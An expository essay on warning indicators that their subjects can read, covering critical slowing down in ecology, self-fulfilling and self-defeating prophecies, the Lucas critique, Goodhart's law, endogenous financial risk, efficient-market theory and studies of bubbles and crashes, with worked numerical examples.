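# Warning Indicators That Their Subjects Can Read: Self-Fulfilling and Self-Defeating Signals of Collapse

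## Warning indicators and what changes when people can read them

A warning indicator is a published or observable number that people take as a sign that a collapse, or some other abrupt change, is becoming more likely. Ecologists compute such numbers for lakes and forests, and supervisors compute them for banks. Unlike a lake, a bank has depositors who can read the report and withdraw their money because of it. If enough of them do, the bank is in more danger than before the report came out. This is called reflexivity, which means that an outcome depends on what the participants believe or hear about it.

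### Slow recovery as a sign of danger

Much of the science of warning indicators developed around systems of the first kind, particularly around tipping points, where a gradual change in conditions produces an abrupt and sometimes irreversible change in the system. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, compare the system to a ball in a well. When the sides are steep, the ball rolls back quickly after a push. As conditions worsen, the well becomes shallower and the ball takes longer to return after the same push. At the tipping point, the well disappears. This lengthening recovery is called critical slowing down, and it is attractive as an indicator because an observer can look for it without knowing where the threshold is.

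The simplest model has one variable. Let x be the distance of the system from its resting state, say the amount of algae in a lake above or below the usual level. A restoring pull and a stream of random shocks move it:

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

Here λ is the recovery rate, σ is the size of the shocks, and dW is the random step of a continuous-time random walk. Without shocks, a deviation shrinks in proportion to exp(−λt), so half of it has gone after a time of about 0.69/λ. Smith and Boers (2023), in *Global vegetation resilience linked to water availability and variability*, used this model (with the opposite sign for λ) to estimate from satellite data how well vegetation recovers. Two formulas follow from it:

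lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−λΔt)

variance = σ²/(2λ)

Lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between one measurement and the next, taken Δt later. The first formula holds because a fraction exp(−λΔt) of any deviation survives until the next measurement, and the shocks in between are independent of that deviation. The second holds because, per unit of time, shocks add σ² to the variance (the average squared deviation) and the pull removes 2λ times the variance, so the two balance when the variance is σ²/(2λ). With weekly measurements and λ equal to 1 per week, the autocorrelation is 0.37 and the variance is σ²/2. If λ drops to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises to 0.90 and the variance becomes ten times as large. As λ approaches zero, the autocorrelation tends to 1 and the variance grows without limit.

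The equation dy/dt = a − y², where a slowly falls as conditions worsen, shows why λ can fall to zero. The system rests at y = √a, and small deviations decay at rate λ = 2√a. When a reaches zero, so does λ. Once a is below zero, there is no resting state and y falls without limit. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation, and most of the theory of early warnings assumes one.

Bigger shocks alone will raise variance but not autocorrelation, because only variance depends on σ. This is one reason researchers usually report the two together. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports rising variability but no slowing of recovery in financial crashes. In the model, a larger σ with an unchanged λ would produce this pattern.

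Warning indicators have a mixed record even when nobody reads them. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes an experiment in which ecologists added a predator to a whole lake to push it towards a sudden change, and kept a neighbouring lake as a control. The warning signals appeared, but the experimenters understood the lake well enough to expect a fold. The review also describes models in which a population collapses after its variance has fallen, and others in which variance and autocorrelation both rise although there is no tipping point.

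Dakos and colleagues found that most early warnings did well in the majority of the published case studies they reviewed. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, found much worse performance in plankton records from nine lakes. Few of the abrupt shifts looked like folds, and most indicators did no better than chance. The difference may come partly from the choice of cases. Papers about tipping points tend to start from a system already believed to have tipped, whereas O'Brien and colleagues included 44 series that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. Their sample is closer to what a lake manager faces, since a manager cannot know beforehand which lake will shift.

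### The assumption that the rules stay fixed

All of this assumes that the system does not respond to the measurement. The formulas treat λ as a property of the lake and its surroundings, and they treat conditions as drifting for reasons unrelated to anyone's reading of the autocorrelation. That assumption is safe for algae, but when analysts estimate λ for a bank or a currency from last year's data, the estimate describes last year's behaviour, and the people involved may behave differently once they see it.

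A high reading may then reflect either worse fundamentals or the reaction to the previous reading. Fundamentals are the conditions that would decide the outcome if nobody reacted to anybody else, such as the value of a bank's assets. The two formulas don't separate these causes, because both work through λ and σ.

People who never see an indicator can still disturb its signals by responding to the system itself. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a model of a forest and a human population in which people value the forest more as it becomes rarer, and weigh that value against social norms and the cost of conservation. Their response could partly mute the warning signals, or bring the forest close to its tipping point and hold it there. A signal could therefore precede either collapse or rescue. According to *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*,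 data on the people gave better warning than data on the environment in many models of this type. These results come from equations in which people follow rules that the modeller chose. Still, they show how easily the link between rising autocorrelation and a coming collapse can break, and an engineer or manager who deliberately steadies a system may have the same effect.

### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

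Sociologists described the human side of the problem long before researchers computed autocorrelations for lakes. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Anxious depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the rumour is true. Merton contrasts the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can alter. He defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false and becomes true through the behaviour it provokes. In a footnote he names the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy fail, but he does not develop the idea.

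The requirement that the prophecy start out false doesn't suit warnings about collapse, since many of them concern banks that are already weak. A definition based on probabilities is more useful. A warning is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. Suppose a bank with poor assets has a one-in-five chance of failing this year, and a newspaper raises that to one in two by printing the bank's figures. The warning is self-fulfilling even though all the figures are correct.

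A self-fulfilling warning is hard to recognise afterwards. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) adds to Merton's definition the condition that at least some of the people involved misread the cause. Depositors, for example, see the bank fail and conclude that they were right to run. Sound and self-fulfilling warnings also look the same from outside, since in both cases a run and a failure follow the warning. Economic historians try to tell them apart by testing whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks predict its failure, and they suspect self-fulfilment where these do not. This is weak evidence, because the unexplained failures may also have causes that the historians could not measure.

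A prediction can also come true because it changes the measurement. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* gives the example of software that forecasts where crime will occur. The police send more patrols to the predicted area, the patrols record more offences there, and the forecast looks accurate even if the amount of crime has stayed the same. A warning indicator can likewise change the recorded statistic without changing the event itself, and checking the indicator against later values of that statistic will not reveal the problem.

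The fullest recent treatment comes from the philosophy of science. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, moves attention from the prediction to the people who react to it. On this account a theory is self-defeating, relative to certain predictions and a certain group of agents, when four things hold:

1. A prediction from the theory was true in an earlier period, and a prediction of the same quantity is false in a later one.
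2. In the later period the agents believe the prediction.
3. Their belief explains their reaction.
4. The reaction is enough to make the prediction false.

A self-fulfilling forecast would have been false but becomes true because people believe it. The standard example of the opposite, a self-defeating forecast, is a prediction of a wheat glut and a low price. Growers believe it and plant less, so the price goes up instead.

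Harel compares two periods because nobody can observe what would have happened had the forecast stayed secret. This works tolerably for wheat, which has a price every year, but badly for collapses, because a country may have one banking crisis in a generation and there is no run of earlier, unread forecasts for comparison. Harel's other main example, the snow leopard, has a related weakness. Biologists predicted its extinction, governments and conservation groups acted, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the species off its endangered list. Harel calls this a clear case of self-defeat, but a species can also be reclassified because of a better count, and the change of status alone does not show which was the cause.

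Harel sorts reactions by whether a forecaster could foresee them and by what the agents want. A weak reaction is foreseeable, and the agents are simply pursuing their own ends, as the wheat growers are. A strong reaction is one that nobody could have foreseen, such as that of an engineer who hears that an asteroid will hit the Earth and invents a way to stop it. In a vicious reaction, the agents want the forecast to fail. Growers who dislike an official wheat price might hold back grain to discredit the economist who set it, and because they act after the forecast is published, they can always make it wrong. Most responses to a bank warning are presumably weak, so forecasters can anticipate them, but a trader who profits from an error may react viciously.

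The reader of a warning indicator may not have to be human. In 1956 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum gave the example of a guided missile: a computer predicts a miss, sends a correction, and the missile hits. The philosopher Roger Buck replied that the missile obeys orders and holds no beliefs. Harel concludes that only agents can react to predictions, that humans are so far the only known agents, and that advanced AI systems could in principle become agents too. Much of this depends on what counts as a belief, but for a bank's stability that matters less than what the reader does. An LLM agent is a large language model that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. If such an agent moves deposits out of a bank when a published number gets worse, the bank loses them whether or not the agent believes anything.

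### A bank queue and a crowded road

Whether a warning fulfils or defeats itself depends largely on how other people's actions change each person's best action. Suppose a bank has 100 equal depositors and can pay only 60 of them at short notice. If 10 people withdraw, a depositor who waits loses nothing and keeps earning interest, but if 70 try to withdraw, one who waits may lose everything. The more people withdraw, the more reason each depositor has to do the same. Economists call such actions strategic complements.

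Suppose a main road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a back road always takes 40 minutes. The main road is 10 minutes faster with 1,000 cars on it and 10 minutes slower with 3,000. Drivers gain less from taking the main road when more of the others take it, which makes their choices strategic substitutes.

A public warning is often news about what other people are going to do. Tell depositors that many others will withdraw, and each has more reason to join them. Tell drivers that 3,000 cars are heading for the main road, and those who believe it take the back road, so the jam does not form. (A forecast of 2,000 cars could survive its own publication, since both routes would then take 40 minutes and nobody would gain by switching.)

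The same idea fits into the model of slow recovery. Suppose that when everyone else does a little more of something than usual, each person wants to do b times that much more, where b is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. If people adjust gradually towards what they want, and we measure time in units of their adjustment time, a deviation of the whole crowd decays at rate λ = 1 − b. With one measurement per unit of time, the lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.37 when people ignore one another (b = 0), 0.82 when b is 0.8, and 0.17 when b is −0.8. So a crowd of depositors who watch each other closely recovers slowly, as a lake near its tipping point does, even if the bank's assets are sound. A warning that makes them watch each other more closely raises b and so lowers λ, the rate that the indicator was supposed to measure.

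The distinction does not settle every case, because different readers can take different actions. A supervisor who sees the same figures as the depositors can arrange a loan for the bank. Indicators also differ in how strongly they affect their subjects. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that a scientific representation's power to change its subject depends on its reach, its acceptance and its relevance to people. An alarming statistic that drew no reaction in a specialist journal may lead depositors to withdraw their money when it appears on the evening news.

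### Three views, and what AI agents might add

There are three main views of what happens to a warning indicator once its subjects can read it. The first is that people who act on the indicator change the behaviour that made it informative, so it stops working. The second is that the warning can itself cause the collapse. The third is that a forecaster who accounts for people's reaction can still publish a warning that proves correct.

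AI agents complicate all three, since they can read public figures, and many of them may run on the same model and react alike. By correcting every small deviation, they might suppress the rise in autocorrelation and variance that signals an approaching collapse, even as the fundamentals keep getting worse. They might produce the same rise in a system that is in no danger if their shared reactions make prices or withdrawals drift together. Or they might amplify the rise by responding to it in ways that slow recovery further, in which case the signal is real and the agents have helped to produce it.

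## The view that acting on an indicator ruins it: Lucas and Goodhart

In the mid-1970s, the economists Robert Lucas and Charles Goodhart set out the standard form of the view that an indicator stops working once people act on it. Lucas was writing about the statistical models that governments used to choose economic policy, and Goodhart about British monetary policy. Their arguments apply to any number that reflects human behaviour, though neither had warnings of collapse in mind. Other economists have since applied them to the risks of the financial system.

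### The Lucas critique

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, starts from the form that nearly all such models shared:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x is whatever the government sets, e is a random shock, and θ is a set of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare two policies, an economist keeps θ fixed and calculates the results of each. Lucas objects that θ summarises people's decision rules, which depend on their expectations, and those expectations depend on policy. A new policy therefore changes θ, and the old estimate no longer applies.

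His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Lucas works with output instead of unemployment. Sellers see the price in their own market at once but learn about the general price level only later. When all prices rise faster than expected, each seller partly mistakes this for stronger demand for their own goods and produces more:

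output = normal output + c × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose c is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation because it has averaged 2% for years. In a year of 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. An economist who plots the data will find that each extra point of inflation brings half a point of output, and may recommend 4% inflation permanently. But once people expect 4%, the term in brackets is zero and output returns to normal, even though the data and the estimated slope were correct. Even c depends on policy, since sellers read less into a price rise when the general price level becomes more erratic.

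The past failure rate of banks with a given reading is a θ of this kind. Once a supervisor adopts a rule based on the reading, the old rate describes banks that were not subject to that rule.

Lucas accepted that forecasters who keep re-estimating their models can do well over a few months, because decision rules usually drift slowly. A tax surcharge that everyone knows to be temporary is an exception, because households adjust to it at once. He also thought that economists could predict the effects of a rule if the government announced it and people understood it. Policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". His critique is therefore a weaker argument against public warnings than its reputation suggests. However, banks that know a supervisor's stress-test model in advance can arrange their portfolios around it.

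Economists responded by building structural models, which describe people's goals and constraints and derive a separate θ for each policy. An early example, *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, simulated constant money growth in two existing models while letting expectations adjust to the policy. A structural model can stay valid after a policy change as long as the goals and constraints stay the same. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, notes that other economists soon applied the same critique to structural models. Governments can change their rules again, and people who know this will allow for both the present rule and the next.

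### Goodhart's law

Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when the authorities put pressure on it to control something. Suppose a central bank notices that spending rises and falls with a certain class of bank deposits, and limits those deposits to hold spending down. Banks and their customers now have a reason to use accounts outside that class, so spending can grow even when the limited deposits do not.

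Most people know the law in a later form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities. Her sentence is about people who are judged by a number and work to improve it, as when a school drills its pupils for an exam. Goodhart's law is about a relation between two quantities, which can fail even if both numbers remain accurate. In the example, the deposit total is still correct but no longer tracks spending. This can happen without anyone cheating, so it is a different problem from traders deliberately pushing an indicator up or down.

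### A leverage ratio before and after a cap

Bank leverage illustrates both arguments. Suppose there are 100 banks, each with capital of 10, and a bank's leverage ratio is the assets on its books divided by its capital. Half of the banks are cautious and hold assets of 100, while the other half are bold and hold 200. In a bad year, assets lose 6% of their value, and a bank fails if its loss is greater than its capital.

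The supervisor notices that only banks with a ratio of 20 fail and caps the ratio at 10. The bold banks move assets into companies that do not appear on their books, but guarantee those companies against loss.

| Bank | Assets on the books | Assets it guarantees elsewhere | Leverage ratio | Loss in a bad year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Survives |
| Bold, before the cap | 200 | 0 | 20 | 12 | Fails |
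| Bold, moves 100 off its books | 100 | 100 | 10 | 12 | Fails |
| Bold, moves only 50 and sells the rest | 100 | 50 | 10 | 9 | Survives |

Before the cap, the ratio predicts failure perfectly because high leverage shows which managers want to take risks. Under the cap, every bank has a ratio of 10, but the managers still want what they wanted before, so the ratio no longer predicts which banks will fail. An analyst who relies on the old data will expect no failures in a year when half the banks may fail.

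In the last row, the ratio is just as useless for prediction, but the cap has saved the bold banks. An indicator's loss of predictive power therefore doesn't show that the policy failed. Until a bad year comes, the supervisor can distinguish the two outcomes only by counting the guarantees.

### Risk models that everyone uses

The leverage example considers each bank separately, but systemic risk, the risk that much of the financial system fails together, also depends on how banks' responses affect one another. Many banks measure market risk by value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, often 1%. If gains and losses follow a bell curve around zero, this 99% value-at-risk is about 2.33 times their standard deviation, so it rises in proportion to volatility, the typical size of price swings. A bank with a fixed value-at-risk limit can hold twice as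 much of an asset when volatility halves and half as much when it doubles.

Danielsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, argues that such models treat markets like the weather, which forecasters cannot change. That assumption does little harm while few traders use the models or while markets are quiet, but in a crisis many banks respond to the same reading with the same trade. He restates Goodhart's law without the word "tend" and adds the corollary that a risk model breaks down when regulators use it. In the Russian crisis of 1998, volatility for some assets rose from 16 to 40, and many institutions broke their risk limits at once. Under the proportional rule above, a bank at its limit would have had to sell 60% of its holding. Almost all the trades were sales, so prices fell further and buyers became harder to find.

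A shared limit can also enlarge a modest shock. Suppose banks together hold 100 units of an asset with a volatility of 16, which puts them at their limit, and outside news raises volatility to 20. The limit now allows only 80 units (100 × 16/20), so they sell 20. If every 10 units sold add 2 points to volatility, those sales raise it to 24. The limit then falls to about 67 units, and the banks have to sell again. This continues until volatility is about 29 and they hold about 55 units. Of the 13-point increase, 4 points came from the news and 9 from the banks' selling.

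Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, use the title term for shocks that arise or grow inside the system, as those 9 points do. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed so badly on its opening day in June 2000 that it then stayed closed for more than 18 months. Whenever the bridge moved, the pedestrians all adjusted their footing at the same moment and pushed it further. In later tests the sway grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then sharply when ten more joined them, so measuring it with 150 people would have given little warning.

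Funds can come to share a rule without a regulator imposing it. Before the stock market crash of October 1987, many used portfolio insurance, a trading rule under which a fund sells shares as their prices fall. Danielsson and Shin cite estimates that formal programmes of this kind covered about $100 billion, around 3% of the market's value. From Wednesday 14 to Friday 16 October the market fell by about 10%. Under the programmes, the funds should have sold about $12 billion of shares, but they had sold only about $4 billion, so they still had a large backlog to sell when trading opened on Monday.

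These episodes are good evidence that shared rules make selling worse, but weaker evidence that the risk models would have worked if fewer people had used them. In Danielsson's own tests on daily data from the 1990s, one common type of model did badly on single assets, with losses exceeding the 99% forecast between 0.37 and 2.18 times as often as they should have. Some of the failures in 1998 may simply have come from models that fitted badly.

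Regulators can also relax a rule when it begins to force sales. British insurers normally had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the authorities suspended this test for several weeks. The suspension probably reduced the selling, but Lucas's argument applies too, because insurers who expect the test to be suspended again have less reason to prepare for a fall.

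### Calm markets and later crises

When volatility is low, the same limits let a bank borrow and buy more. In the years before 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management made large profits from small price differences between similar bonds. Other traders copied it, and Danielsson and Shin describe how the quiet markets encouraged them to borrow more.

*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) models how financial institutions can both dampen and amplify volatility. The institutions care only about expected profit, but they must keep value-at-risk below their capital. Outside news alone would produce a volatility of 40% a year, a figure chosen to resemble fairly risky shares. When institutions have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks and volatility stays below 40%. As losses reduce their capital, they have to sell, and volatility climbs well above 40%. Traders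 in the model always estimate current volatility correctly, because the solution requires their beliefs to match what happens. An outside analyst would go wrong by treating a calm reading as a fixed property of the market. An indicator can therefore be accurate today, with everyone acting on it, and still be a poor guide to how the system will behave after a loss.

If this is right, long calm periods should come before crises. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested this on 60 countries over up to 211 years, a sample of 3,700 country-years and 259 banking crises. They calculated the volatility of inflation-adjusted monthly share returns for each country and year, estimated its slow-moving trend from past data only, and measured deviations above and below that trend separately. They then tested whether the average deviations over the previous five years predicted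 the start of a crisis, controlling for income, inflation, government debt, political institutions and recent crises.

With these other factors included, long spells of low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. A 1% fall in volatility below its trend went with a 1.01% rise in the probability of a crisis. The effect was smaller with averages over one year (0.64%) or ten (0.84%), which suggests that calm has to last some years before people take it for granted, and that after a decade it no longer seems unusual. Credit and bank leverage also rose after calm periods, in smaller samples that began in the 1960s and 1980s.

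Danielsson and colleagues tested low volatility as a warning by calculating the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen pre-crisis observation as riskier than a randomly chosen quiet one. The chance was 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. That is respectable, but a typical rich country has a crisis only about once every 37 years, or 27 times in 1,000 country-years. Over that many country-years, an indicator of this quality might catch about 70% of crises and raise an alarm in about 30% of quiet years, which would produce 19 correct alarms and 292 false ones.

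The link also depends on the period. It is absent between 1800 and 1913, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. It is also absent in a sample of 24 richer countries from 1967 to 2006, although it appears for the same countries over the full two centuries. Lucas would expect a relation that depends on people's behaviour to vary with their institutions. By the same reasoning, it could change again if supervisors followed the recommendation in *Learning from History* and treated calm as a warning. Banks might then take less risk in calm years, and calm would no longer be a useful warning.

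In January 2025, Danielsson still argued on the website Models and Risk that modern risk forecasting can create a false sense of security. His 2018 results complicate that position because they show that a risk measure can be useful if the analyst treats a low value as a reason for concern.

### The credit-to-GDP gap since Basel III

Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the crisis of 2007–2008, comes close to testing Goodhart's law because it made an indicator with a good record part of policy. That indicator, the credit-to-GDP gap, is the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to national income and the ratio's long-run trend. A large positive gap means borrowing has grown unusually fast. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) compared several variables and found the gap was the best signal for when banks should build up extra capital. Credit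 spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, were better at showing when to release it.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) made the gap a common starting point for setting that extra capital, normally between zero and 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. But it told authorities to use judgement rather than follow the gap mechanically, and warned that the gap could mislead, for example by rising only because national income had fallen.

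Authorities seem to have used this freedom. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that authorities across Europe followed neither the Basel guide nor the variables that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends. The main influences on their decisions were a policy of keeping some buffer even in normal times and how countries fund their banking supervision. Goodhart's law concerns regularities under pressure, and the gap has been under much less pressure than its official status suggests. If the gap has kept its predictive power, that is only weak evidence against the law.

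Döme and Sigmund also calculate that if authorities had applied the guide before 2007–2008, European banks would have had enough capital to cover the 240 billion euros that governments spent on stabilising them. This is a useful measure of scale, but it is open to Lucas's objection because banks might have responded to a higher requirement by lending less, which would have reduced their losses, or by moving loans to companies outside the rule, which could have hidden the losses.

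The gap also has faults unrelated to people's reactions. *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011) found that later revisions to the American gap were as large as the gap itself, mostly because it is hard to estimate a trend at the end of a series. The paper appeared before any country had used the buffer, so Goodhart's law cannot explain the revisions. Two economists at the Bank for International Settlements tested several repairs, but these had problems too, according to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*.

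Recent work is more favourable. A South African study, *Credit gap as real-time early warning indicator of financial imbalances* (2025), found that a gap calculated only from data available at the time correctly predicted 75% of the turning points in the country's financial cycle. Boum Galiana and Bouvatier (2025) found that adding forecasts of credit and income helps identify credit booms early. Both results suggest that the gap still carries information about credit, but they do not settle whether it predicts crises as well as it did before Basel III. Turning points and booms are much more common than banking crises, and there have been too few crises since 2010 for a convincing comparison.

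Even a clear fall in the gap's record of predicting crises would be hard to interpret. The buffer is mainly meant to let banks absorb losses and keep lending after a credit boom, and the Basel Committee treats any slowing of the boom as a side benefit. If the buffer works, a large gap will more often end without a crisis, and statisticians will count those cases as false alarms. Supervisors could learn more by checking whether banks raised capital when the gap widened, whether they used it when losses came, and whether lending moved to firms the rules don't cover.

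## The view that a forecastable crash cannot exist

Lucas and Goodhart both accepted that an indicator can work until people act on it. Some financial economists go further and argue that a public forecast of a market crash could not work even once. Traders would sell as soon as they believed it, so the price would fall before the forecast date. The argument applies best to asset prices, because traders can react to a forecast within seconds.

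### Why a known crash would come early

Suppose a share costs 100 on Monday morning, when everyone learns that it will fall to 80 on Friday. Anyone who still owns it on Thursday night will lose 20, so owners try to sell on Thursday, and no buyer will pay more than 80. That moves the fall to Thursday. But traders can work this out on Wednesday, and the same reasoning then moves the fall to Wednesday, and so on back to Monday morning. The forecast gets the size of the fall right and the date wrong. (A central bank that defends a fixed exchange rate can hold the price up for a while, so currency crises work differently.)

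Now suppose traders give the forecast only an even chance of being right. On Friday the share will be worth either 80 or 100, an average of 90. If we ignore interest and assume that traders don't mind risk, the price drops to 90 at once and then rises or falls by 10 on Friday. A fall on Friday is still possible, but nobody can expect to profit by selling at 90 beforehand.

In 1965 the economist Paul Samuelson, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*, turned this reasoning into a theorem: price changes are uncorrelated with earlier price changes. In its simplest form:

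expected price tomorrow, given what traders know today = price today

Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. Samuelson also considered prices that grow at a constant average rate, as they must for investors to earn interest.

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices "fully reflect" the available information. This definition is too general to test, so he added an assumption about the return investors require for a given risk. In an efficient market, no trading rule based on the available information can then earn more than this return on average. Fama distinguished three kinds of information: past prices, everything else that is public, and what only insiders know. A published warning indicator belongs to the second kind. He called full efficiency an "extreme null hypothesis" that he did not expect to be literally true, but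 he found no important evidence against it for past prices or public information.

The theory rules out a public forecast that lets traders make money after allowing for risk. It allows a high probability of a crash, provided that investors earn enough in the meantime to compensate for it, and it allows forecasts of how much prices will swing, since these don't reveal the direction. The theory is strongest over short periods. Sims, in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, argues that prices should be unpredictable over small units of time, but that economists should not build the same property into long-term projections. A forecast of a crash on Friday therefore conflicts with the theory much more directly than a forecast of trouble within three years.

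The theory is also hard to refute because any test of it must assume what return traders require. If an indicator predicts low returns, traders may have overlooked it, or they may have accepted a low return for some other reason.

### Rising crash risk and faster growth

Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, in *Crashes as Critical Points*, worked out what prices should do when everyone knows that a crash is possible but nobody knows when it will come. Let κ be the fraction of the price p that a crash would wipe out. Let h be the hazard rate, the probability of a crash per unit of time if none has happened yet. Over a short time dt, ordinary growth at rate μ adds μp dt to the price. With probability h dt a crash removes κp. If traders can expect neither a gain nor a loss, these must balance:

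μp dt − κp × h dt = 0, so μ = κh

Expected growth before the crash therefore equals the size of the crash times its hazard. If a 20% crash has a hazard of 10% a month, the price has to grow by 2% a month (0.20 × 0.10) while no crash has come, on top of the return investors would want from an asset that could not crash.

At this hazard, a share has about a 30% chance of getting through a year without a crash, in which case a starting price of 100 rises to about 127. In the other 70% of cases, the price ends the year at 88 on average, assuming it stays flat after the crash. The average over all cases is 100, though an investor could mistake the share for a wonderful asset by ignoring the crashes, or for an obvious bubble by looking only at them.

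In the model, the hazard rises because traders increasingly imitate one another, until many of them may sell at the same moment. A simple version is

h = B × (T − t)^(−α), with α between 0 and 1

where T is the date at which the bubble ends and B sets the scale. Take B = 0.1, α = 0.5 and time in months. The hazard is 2.5% a month when T is 16 months away, 5% at four months and 10% at one month. For a 20% crash, the required growth rises from 0.5% to 2% a month over the same period. A price that climbs ever faster may therefore be a warning that traders have already taken into account.

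Everyone in the model knows T, the most likely time for a crash, but nobody can profit from knowing it. This is possible only because the bubble may end without a crash, as it does about 45% of the time in the example. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit point out in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* that if a crash by T were certain, rational traders would anticipate it and the model would unravel, as the Friday forecast did.

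In the same paper, Kirill Ilinski's objection is that people buy into a bubble because they expect prices to rise, whereas the model's expected return is zero. Johansen and colleagues reply that zero is the average over all outcomes, including a crash, and that the price does rise until a crash occurs. They also allow for investors who dislike risk and treat the hazard as, for example, twice its true size. The required growth in the example then doubles to 4% a month, and holding the asset becomes profitable on average. An economist could not tell from the returns alone whether investors were being careless or demanding compensation for the risk.

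A warning could still move prices in a market like this. Suppose an asset will be worth 100 in a year if no crash comes, and a crash would take off 20%. With a hazard of 5% a month, the price has to grow by 1% a month, so it should be about 89 today. If a supervisor then correctly warns that the hazard is 10%, and everyone believes it, the price has to grow by 2% a month to reach 100, so it should immediately fall by 11%, to about 79.

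In the basic model, the hazard is set outside the model, and neither prices nor announcements change it. Johansen and colleagues also sketch a version in which a higher price makes the hazard rise faster, which they compare to the self-fulfilling currency and debt crises of the 1990s. This version is closer to the problem of warnings that people can read, but it assumes the size of the feedback.

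### Why informed traders may hold on

The argument about Friday's crash depends on traders being both able and willing to sell. *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* points out that the hazard model assumes a rational trader will sell an unlimited amount of the asset short if the expected price is below today's price. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. If the price doubles first, the short seller has lost as much as the original sale brought in and may have to give up before the crash arrives. Few people can afford to hold a losing short position for two years, even if they are right that a crash is coming.

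Some traders may not even want to sell. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), the economists Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier describe traders who notice a bubble at different times, without knowing how many others have noticed it. The bubble bursts only when enough of them sell, and no trader is large enough to burst it alone, so each has a reason to stay in for a while and collect the gains.

Suppose a share is rising by 3% a month and will lose 20% if the bubble bursts. If the chance of bursting this month is 10%, a trader who stays in gains 0.7% on average (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20). If the chance is 15%, the trader loses 0.45% on average. The chance depends on how many others are about to sell, so selling is a strategic complement: each trader has more reason to sell when others do, as with withdrawing money from a weak bank. A public announcement can burst the bubble even if every trader already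 knew its contents, because each now knows that the others have heard it too. On this account, a published warning may do more to determine when a crash happens than to predict it.

Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel looked for such behaviour in the technology boom of the late 1990s. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), they found that hedge funds, which were better placed than most investors to bet against the boom, held large amounts of technology shares and often sold particular shares before their prices fell. This fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's account well. The study's data covered the shares that funds owned but not their short positions, so each fund's overall bet is somewhat uncertain.

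The investor George Soros makes a more basic objection in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). In the efficient-market argument, the price of an asset either matches its value or misses it. Soros argues that the price also changes the value, a two-way influence he calls reflexivity. A company with a high share price can issue new shares on good terms and use the money to buy profitable rivals, and the larger profits then seem to justify the price. When the price falls, the company loses this source of growth and its prospects get worse. This explains why traders may be unable to identify a bubble while it is growing, since the profits are real. But the theory is of little help in predicting when prices will turn, and it is hard to test because it fits both booms that continue and booms that collapse.

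### What happened after prices doubled

Fama has defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and he doubts that anyone can identify one in advance. In WNIN's *What's a Bubble* (2013), he complained that after each crash the media celebrate somebody who predicted it without checking that person's earlier predictions. He said he would be convinced if Robert Shiller, an economist famous for warning of the technology and housing bubbles, could predict the next ten, and Shiller thought he probably could if he lived long enough.

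*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) uses a quicker test. It takes every case between 1928 and 2012 in which the shares of an American industry returned at least 100% over two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. This sample includes the booms that historians forget because no crash followed. The paper then tracks each industry for two more years and counts a crash if prices fell by 40% or more from any point in that period. The table shows the results for several sizes of boom.

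| Rise over two years of at least | Episodes | Share that crashed | Average return over the next two years, compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% |

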